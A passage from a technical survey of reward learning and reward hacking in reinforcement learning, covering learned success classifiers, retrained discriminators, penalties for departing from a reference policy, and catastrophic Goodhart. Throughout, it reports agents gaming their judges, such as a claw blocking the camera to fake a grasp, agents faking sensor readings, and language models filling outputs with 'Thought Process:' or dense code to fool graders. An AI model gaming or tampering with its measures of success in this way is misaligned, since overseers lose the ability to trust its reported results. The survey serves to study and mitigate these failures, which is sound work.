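To specify the order fully, the designer would have to match whole runs. Ke and colleagues note that the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length, so estimating their distribution takes a great many samples. With 10 states and 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ possible runs. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* adds that comparing whole runs gives the agent only one score per run, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can't normally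 use. An easier option is to add memory to the state, such as how long ago the guard checked each door, but the designer then has to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

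## Whether the agent can exploit a learned measure of success

After a designer chooses what the agent's states should match, a program still has to measure whether they match it, and this program is usually a trained model. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward was the success probability output by an image classifier. The arm learned an odd movement for which the classifier gave a probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker.

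The classifier had learned from examples of success and failure, but none of the failures looked like this. Training does little to control a classifier's output on pictures unlike its examples, so, as Singh points out, the examples of failure would have to cover every situation the robot could get into. Suppose a robot can reach a million states, and its classifier is right about 99.9% of them but wrongly labels the rest as successes. The robot can then collect the full reward in 1,000 states without doing the task. Training pushes it towards whichever of these is easiest to reach, which is reward hacking even though nobody wrote the reward function by hand.

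### Events and queries

Fu and colleagues designed VICE (variational inverse control with events) partly to prevent this. An *event* is something the designer wants to happen, such as the object being on the marker. The variable eₜ is 1 if the event happens at step t and 0 otherwise. A model estimates pₜ, the probability that eₜ is 1 given the agent's state and action. The agent never has to observe the event itself.

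The designer also chooses a *query*, which specifies when the event should happen. The table compares two runs of three steps. In run A, pₜ is 0.5 at every step. In run B, it is 0.1, 0.1 and then 0.95.

| Query | What it asks for | Probability | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | The event at every step | p₁p₂p₃ | 0.125 | 0.0095 |
| AT | The event at a chosen step, here the last | p₃ | 0.5 | 0.95 |
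| ANY | The event at least once | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) | 0.875 | 0.96 |

ALL favours run A, while the other two favour run B. The logarithm of the ALL probability is the sum of ln pₜ over the steps, so this query amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with ln pₜ as the reward, plus an entropy bonus. ANY needs a different rule. If qₜ is the probability that the event happens at least once from step t onwards, then along a given run

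$$q_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,q_{t+1}$$

Fu and colleagues argue that choosing the right query can reduce reward hacking. Under ANY, a vacuum robot that has certainly cleaned the floor once gains nothing by dumping the dirt and cleaning again. But this works only if the probabilities are right. If the classifier gives an oddly lit dirty floor a 30% chance of being clean, a robot that stays there for ten steps has an ANY probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. The formula treats each step as an independent chance of success, although the classifier is repeating the same mistake.

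To isolate the effect of the query, Fu and colleagues first wrote the event probabilities by hand. A simulated arm had to throw a block to a target. The block's average distance from the target was about the same under ANY (0.61) and ALL (0.59), but its minimum distance was smaller under ANY (0.25) than under ALL (0.36). This difference is small compared with the variation between the five trials. The figures for a second task, which used a simulated runner, are hard to interpret because the ALL agent's minimum distance (2.01) is larger than its average (1.33).

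### Treating the agent's own states as failures

VICE learns the probabilities from success examples by repeatedly retraining a discriminator. In each round, the agent tries the task, and the program trains the discriminator to tell the success examples from the states and actions in those attempts, then updates the policy. The attempts serve as the failures, so nobody has to collect failures in advance. If a robot finds an arm movement that the discriminator wrongly scores as a success, it repeats the movement, which then appears among the failures in the next round and loses its high score.

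The discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\hat p(s,a)}{\hat p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here p̂ is the part the network learns, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals ln p̂ − ln π. The first term is higher for states and actions that resemble success, and the second is an entropy bonus.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, using states from a random policy as the failures. They also trained an agent on the true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The tasks were a maze seen from above, a four-legged "ant" that had to crawl to a point 3 metres away, and an arm that had to push a cylinder to a target. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials:

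| | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | |

The fixed classifier failed on the ant and pusher tasks. VICE beat even the true reward on both, probably because its scores rise gradually as the agent approaches the goal. The fixed classifier may have failed because the agents exploited it or because it gave them too little guidance, and the distances don't show which.

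Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained a small language model to imitate answers from GPT-5-Chat, using as the reward the score of a discriminator, a model trained to tell the two models' answers apart. When they froze the discriminator, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments) that were very different from GPT-5-Chat's. When they kept retraining the discriminator, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) applies the same remedy to a program that chooses chords to accompany a musician, adding a retrained discriminator's score to the program's existing reward.

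The difference between frozen and retrained judges is like the difference between maximising a score and matching a distribution. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best score for telling a teacher's answers from a student's is ln teacher(x) − ln student(x), plus a constant that depends only on the question. Lee and colleagues' exploring agent used the same score, with the target in place of the teacher. In one of Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues' examples, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse, so A scores 2.77 points more than B. If the judge is frozen at this point, a student that maximises the score will always choose A. If the judge keeps adapting, the gap shrinks to zero when the student also gives A 80% of the time.

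The same paper identifies a weakness of retraining the judge only on the student's latest answers. If the student switches from inventing facts to refusing to answer, the judge's training data then contains many refusals and few inventions, so the judge can lose its ability to penalise inventions while the student can still produce them. The remedy is to take half of each of the judge's training batches from earlier rounds, which raised the student's results by 1 to 2 percentage points on average and reduced the number of times the judge's accuracy fell below chance from six to one.

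### Asking a person

VICE needs many success examples (10,000 in the pushing task). *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number to about 80 images by having the robot query a person about whether some of its own images showed success.

At fixed intervals, the robot asks about one image recorded since its last question, the one its classifier rates most likely to be a success. The more common strategy of asking about the images on which the classifier is most uncertain worked less well. The policy is trained to reach states with high scores, so the errors it can exploit are failures that score highly, and asking about the highest-scoring images finds them.

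Singh and colleagues tested this on a real robot, with 25 to 75 questions per task and one to four hours of practice. The table gives success rates over ten trials:

| | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

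When the researchers used questions alone, they added each image the person labeled to the classifier's training data, whether it showed success or failure. In the combined method, they added an image only if the person said it showed success, because VICE already treats everything the robot does as failure. So the person mainly supplied more examples of success, while retraining the classifier countered the exploits.

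### When successes count as failures

Treating all the agent's states as failures is reasonable while the agent is incompetent, but once it has learned the task, it is often in successful states. Xu and Denil (2019) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that a discriminator can then separate the agent's successes from the examples only by irrelevant features, such as the lighting. As the agent improves, training increasingly pushes the discriminator towards those features.

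Their solution is to treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture. Let η be the fraction of them that are successes. If the examples are typical successes, then

$$(1-\eta)\,\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{failure}) = \Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{agent}) - \eta\,\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{example})$$

where "yes" means that the classifier reports success. Suppose η is 0.3, and the classifier says yes to 40% of the agent's states and 95% of the examples. The right-hand side is 0.115, so the classifier is wrong about 0.115/0.7, or 16%, of the failures. Training can reduce this 16% without teaching the classifier to reject the agent's real successes. In Xu and Denil's experiments, the approach beat a strong version of GAIL by a large margin. It requires an estimate of η, though, and η rises as the agent improves.

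Retraining also can't correct an error in a state the agent has never visited. If an unfamiliar state scores too low, the agent may never go there, which is the coverage problem described earlier. If it scores too high, the agent has to visit the state before it can become a negative example. This does little harm in a simulator, but a real robot would have to break a vase before retraining could correct a high score for broken vases. For judges trained on states that people have scored, Xu and Denil add a second classifier that recognises states similar to the scored ones, and they set the reward to zero everywhere else. This removes the false high scores but also gives the agent less reason to explore.

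### Fooling the camera

Even a judge that classifies every image correctly can reward the wrong outcome if the agent controls what the image shows. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment where people watched a simulated claw from a single viewpoint and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object when it wasn't. Replacing a learned judge with a person therefore doesn't help if the person sees the same misleading image.

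Matching a target distribution doesn't prevent exploitation either. If the success examples are images, the target is a distribution over images, not over the states of the world that the designer wanted to change. An agent that produces exactly the right images by blocking the camera therefore has a divergence of zero from the target, and no amount of retraining would make its images distinguishable from those of real successes.

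*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses this problem with a gridworld. The agent's task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of that area. It can also add fake diamonds to its view, like taping pictures of diamonds to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

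If the agent navigates with the same camera as the judge, it has some reason to keep the view clear. Giving the judge a separate camera removes this reason, so a designer who does this to make the check more independent could strengthen the agent's incentive to tamper.

One possible remedy is to give the judge the whole history of observations and actions. In the gridworld, such a judge could reward only the moves that bring a real diamond to the goal area. If a fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task, then some history-based reward avoids the problem. But a designer who had to write down the correct moves to define that reward could program the robot to make them instead.

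In 2012, Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy, basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that remembers taping a picture to its lens should not believe that it has found a diamond. But the designer must know how the agent stores its beliefs. For example, one model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another records it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switches the model from one format to the other, the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

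Adding more sensors may not be enough, because a capable agent could tamper with several at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four text datasets for testing whether a method can distinguish real good outcomes from cases where the agent has manipulated all the measurements. The methods can learn from trusted cases, where people understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering.

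### Recent judges

Vision-language models contain far more knowledge about the world than a classifier trained on 80 images, but robots still exploit them. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. The robots succeeded at least half the time on only seven tasks when GPT-5 estimated progress, and on five when Gemini did. Most failures were reward hacking, in which the model's estimate of progress was high but the robot made little real progress.

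Their own judge, SOLE-R1, achieved this on 24 tasks, and its failures more often came from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from. Its training videos included attempts the researchers had spoiled by adding random movements or playing sections backwards. Leaving real failed attempts out of the training videos made reward hacking much more common. This supports Singh's explanation that the pushing robot's classifier had not seen enough kinds of failure.

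In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using rewards from a vision-language model. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The researchers then used 3 to 10 demonstrations to improve the model's instructions before training. A second model proposed new wordings, and a program scored each one by the share of unfinished states that the first model correctly rejected when using it, plus 0.01 times the share of successes that the first model recognised. A perfect wording scores 1.01, but one that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00. The search often got stuck on such wordings, so they ran it several times from different starting points. The improved instructions helped both simulated robots and a real one.

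Text-based judges have similar problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checks, describes a language model whose judge could be fooled by phrases that normally introduce reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and made it report success. Adding a style check stopped this. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer-using agents most often err by accepting unfinished tasks, because they rely more on the agent's written history than on the screen.

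Better judges make fewer obvious mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a Gemini model built for robotics that gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. *Robometer* (2026) reports that its own judge identified 18 successes with no false positives in one test during robot training. But *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that robots could exploit this judge too, in a way that the usual checks missed.

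They asked a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it sometimes opened the upper drawer by mistake. They then trained it either on Robometer's scores or on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete:

| | Share before training | Robometer's average score | Change with Robometer | Change with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
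| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.61 | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Other failures | 68.7% | about 0.18 | −21.1 points | −15.5 points |

A designer who watched only the success rate would have thought the training was going well. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, which made it look accurate, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved little. It scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

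Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights each outcome by e^{r/β}. When the penalty weight β is large, the share of an outcome c changes according to

$$\frac{d \ln \text{share}(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{average score of } c - \text{average score of all attempts}$$

The average score over all attempts was 0.32. Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both scored above that, so training made both more common. Opening the wrong drawer only had to score higher than a typical failure for this to happen, even if it scored lower than opening the right one.

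The problem carried over to a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training in simulation with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward. In another task, the simulated arm had to stack a red cube and ignore one of nearly the same colour. It chose between them by position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. In one arrangement, Robometer gave the wrong stacks a higher average score than the right ones. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and they rose from 20% to 69%.

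This suggests a test to run before training. The designer lets the untrained policy attempt the task, labels the outcomes and checks whether any important kind of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. The test's prediction was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But the designer has to know which kinds of failure to look for, and the untrained policy has to produce some of them.

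Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, redraws the images and has Robometer score the new ones. Opening the wrong drawer now earns nothing, because the new images show it as it was before the attempt. With this reward, the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose only from 14% to 16%, and the robot stopped stacking the wrong cube. The repair works because it uses the simulator's record of where every object is, rather than relying only on what the camera saw. A robot that learns entirely in the real world has no such record.

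## Whether staying close to a distribution limits the harm of a wrong goal

A designer who can't repair a faulty reward can still limit how far training moves the agent from already acceptable behaviour. Experiments with this safeguard are the closest available test of Millidge's claim that matching does less damage than maximising. In these experiments, the agent maximises a wrong reward but is penalised for departing from a *reference policy*, a policy thought to be safe.

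A goal distribution describes what the designer wants to happen, while a reference policy shows only how someone or something, such as a human driver, already behaves. An agent kept close to a reference policy still gets its goal from the reward. If it copied the reference perfectly, it would never improve on it.

As with language models, a KL penalty turns maximising reward into matching a target distribution, and if the reference distribution is uniform, that target is the same as Millidge's. The experiments therefore test a version of matching in which the designer starts from a reference much better than a uniform one.

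### When a good measure stops being good

A few autonomous cars can smooth traffic for everyone. Suppose a designer wants them to shorten commutes but rewards average speed, because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. In a simulator, an agent trained on this reward stopped its car on the on-ramp and left it there. The highway sped up because nobody was merging, but the drivers stuck behind the car never arrived.

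Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking on this pattern. A *proxy* is the reward the agent trains on, and the true reward is what the designer cares about. A *correlated proxy* has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations the reference policy never enters, such as when a car stays parked on the on-ramp forever.

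### Close in actions, far apart in states

A designer can measure closeness by comparing actions in each state or by comparing the distributions of visited states. The two measures can give very different results because small changes in action accumulate into large changes in which states the agent visits.

Suppose a tidying robot takes a shortcut past a vase on 1% of its steps, and the shortcut always knocks the vase over. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the vase is broken for about half of the robot's discounted time. If training raises the share of shortcuts to 2%, the vase is broken for about 66% of that time. KL(agent‖reference), which compares the robot after training with the robot before it, is 0.004 on actions but 0.057 on visited states, about 14 times as large.

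Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the agent sets the insulin dose and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the reference policy's but pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that penalising differences in action probabilities can't guarantee safety in general. For any f-divergence between action probabilities, and any increasing function of it used as the penalty, they construct a four-state environment where some policy raises the penalised score but lowers the true reward.

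For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two measures are the same because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the measures to start to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

### A guarantee for visited states

With a penalty on visited states, a guarantee is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² divergence over state-action pairs:

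$$\chi^2(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{reference}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\text{agent}(s,a)^2}{\text{reference}(s,a)} - 1$$

Let Δ be the agent's gain over the reference, in standard deviations of the reward under the reference. They prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the agent has gained 0.4 on the proxy and its χ² divergence is 0.25. If r is 0.8, the true reward has risen by at least 0.125. If r is only 0.5, the bound is −0.07, so the true reward may have fallen.

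The guarantee does not cover policies that do things the reference policy never does. It can also be too cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy beats the reference on both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy can raise the bound above zero, so a designer who relied on the bound would keep the reference.

Their algorithm is called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), where "occupancy" means visitation. It uses a discriminator to estimate how much more often the agent visits each state-action pair than the reference does. It then lowers the proxy reward by a penalty that grows with this ratio.

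### Five wrong rewards

Besides the traffic and insulin tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues tested three others. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy reward left out the political downsides of restrictions. In a gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes earned extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looked watered. In the last task, a language model trained on the scores of a small reward model, and a much larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

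In traffic, the reference imitated a standard model of human driving. The insulin reference imitated a controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and the pandemic reference imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government policies. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best version and weight of each penalty (higher is better):

| | Reference | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visited states | Trained on true reward |
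|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | – |

Without a penalty for departing from its reference, every agent did much worse than that reference. Staying close prevented this in all five tasks, which is good evidence that closeness can limit the harm of a wrong reward. Penalising differences in visited states also allowed more improvement than penalising differences in actions. In the insulin task, the penalty on states closed 86% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward, while the penalty on actions closed none of it.

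But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty weights that scored best on the true reward, which a designer who has only a wrong reward can't do. The choice of weight matters a lot. In traffic, a χ² penalty on state-action pairs gave the −1.15 in the table with a weight of 0.00004, but −54.35 with a weight of 0.00001, which is almost as bad as no penalty.

The choice of divergence also matters. If the agent is 100 times as likely as the reference to take an action, that action counts as ln 100, or 4.6, in the average that defines KL(agent‖reference), but as 99 in the average that defines χ². In the language task, another model compared the trained models' answers with the reference's. Models trained with χ² won 52–54% of the comparisons in all five runs. Models trained with KL won 12–54%, with the low end due to one run that ended in reward hacking.

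### Errors too large for the penalty

In the earlier example, three outcomes had true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. When the designer wrongly scored the last one 3, a matcher chose it 67% of the time. If the wrong score is 10, the matcher chooses it 99.95% of the time and gets an average true reward below 0.001, so it is hardly safer than a maximiser.

Staying close to a reference distribution limits harm only if the bad outcome is rare enough under that reference. With a KL penalty of weight β = 1 and a reference that produces the bad outcome 1% of the time, the agent still chooses it 98% of the time. If the reference produces it once in a million times, the agent chooses it 0.4% of the time. Whether the penalty limits harm therefore depends on whether larger errors become rare under the reference faster than their exponential weight grows.

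In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. They prove that if scores under the reference are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL(agent‖reference), some policy has an average score above the target and stays within the limit.

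The proof gives a little extra probability to extreme scores. Suppose the agent copies the reference, except that it raises the probability of a score above t to 10/t. This adds roughly 10 or more to its average score, whatever t is. The table shows what this costs when the reference's probability of a score above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, or e^{−t}, which is light-tailed:

| t | Agent's chance of a score above t | KL(agent‖reference), heavy tail | KL(agent‖reference), light tail | χ², heavy tail |
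|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 | 100,000,000 |

In the last row, the agent departs from the reference only once in 100,000 tries. With a heavy tail, this raises the average score as much as before but adds very little to the KL penalty. If the extreme scores are errors, the agent's true reward is no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

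They note that the weakness remains when the penalty applies to visited states. Changing the divergence helps more. In the table, χ² grows as the KL divergence shrinks, because the average score can rise by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues also use this inequality. But if the tail falls no faster than 1/t², the standard deviation is infinite and χ² provides no limit either.

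The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed level. The agent can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence.

They prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a grader scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores may go mostly to mediocre answers, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

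Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language to find out which case is realistic. The scores looked light-tailed on text from a chatbot, though one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. Using the best example 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so exploiting it would not be worthwhile. They did not search all possible texts, and future rewards may have heavier tails.

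Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but this can be a mistake. Profits from trading shares, for example, really are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a capped reward would treat a ruinous loss as no worse than a large one.

### Preparing for the worst proxy

ORPO trusts one proxy and penalises distance. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference. An imagined adversary picks the one under which the agent does worst, much as Eysenbach and colleagues' adversary picked the base rates. The agent's guaranteed gain over the reference is then

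$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, this comes to 0.32 − 0.18, or 0.14. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues was 0.125, so the new one promises slightly more for the same behaviour.

Liu and colleagues trained agents on the same five tasks. These agents had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's and earned competitive true rewards. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, the team also sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several levels of correlation. Over a wide range of levels, their method had the highest average reward and the least variation.

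They also found that the original ORPO program gave the discriminator too few updates to estimate the ratio well. As a result, in some tasks its agents still visited states and actions that the reference never did, where the penalty should have been enormous. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits, so part of the improvement came from measuring closeness better.

In a second version, the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The adversary's weights then show the designer which features the policy is most vulnerable to. This version lost much of its advantage when the test rewards included features missing from training.

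Both versions still need a value for r. Liu and colleagues selected it by worst-case reward, without using the true reward. But the set of possible rewards also changes with r, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the real correlation is lower than the designer assumes.

### Does any penalty weight work?

A penalty has to discourage hacking without discouraging real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether one weight can do both. They compared a safe policy, which served as the reference, an intended policy trained on the true reward, and a hacking policy trained on the wrong one. Let J be a policy's score under the wrong reward and D its divergence from the safe policy. If the hacking policy is further from the safe one than the intended policy is, the weight λ must satisfy

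$$\frac{J_{\text{hacking}} - J_{\text{intended}}}{D_{\text{hacking}} - D_{\text{intended}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{intended}} - J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{intended}}}$$

Suppose the safe, intended and hacking policies score 1, 5 and 20, and have divergences of 0, 2 and 3. For the intended policy to have the highest score after the divergence penalty, the penalty's weight would have to be above 15 to rule out the hacking policy and below 2 to rule out the safe one, which is impossible. If the hacking policy's divergence were 12, any weight between 1.5 and 2 would work.

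Opryshko and colleagues used four gridworlds. In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards but gets a false bonus at the bottom. In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses points for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the reward for delivering a rock from −1 to 10, while a diamond earns 1.

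They trained the safe policy in versions without these exploits. To turn what each agent had learned into a policy with some randomness, they either made better actions more likely (softmax) or took the best action except for a random one 5% of the time (ε-greedy). The table gives the share of ten runs in which some weight ranked the intended policy above both others:

| Policy and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
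|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a suitable weight. In the others, the suitable weight could differ from run to run, and a designer who didn't know the true reward wouldn't know which weight to use.

The study compares three finished policies and doesn't train any agent with the penalty. An agent trained with it might learn a fourth policy that improves on the safe one without hacking. So the table shows that the penalty often can't select the intended policy, but it doesn't show that the penalty can't help.

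Opryshko and colleagues propose screening each new experience instead. Their program predicts how the agent would behave after training with and without the experience, then scores both behaviors using what the agent has learned to value so far. The program discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs no reference policy, but it does need initial data without reward hacking, and it can't reject an exploit that the agent already values.

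### When closeness helps

The tomato gridworlds show how much the result depends on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added 10% random actions, so the best policy was already close to the reference. Their agent easily improved on the reference. Opryshko and colleagues took their reference from a version of the gridworld without the bucket, and usually found no penalty weight that favoured the intended policy. The two studies also used different tests, but the contrast makes sense because a penalty for distance from the reference works best when the designer already has nearly the right behaviour.

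The errors also have to be limited in size. In Rocks and Diamonds, one false reward of 10 is worth as much as ten diamonds, and a penalty strong enough to outweigh it may also outweigh the improvement the designer wants.

Finally, it must be possible to improve on the reference in familiar states. In the pandemic task, the best penalised agent closed only 21% of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward, possibly because much better policies differed too much from what governments had tried. Neither guarantee applies to actions the reference never takes, and under Liu and colleagues' worst case the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

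Designers often want goal distributions for states that no existing policy reaches. A target made only from a wrong reward can make bad outcomes common, because it isn't based on safe behaviour in which they are rare. Using real examples reduces this risk only to the extent that the examples came from behaviour the designer would accept.
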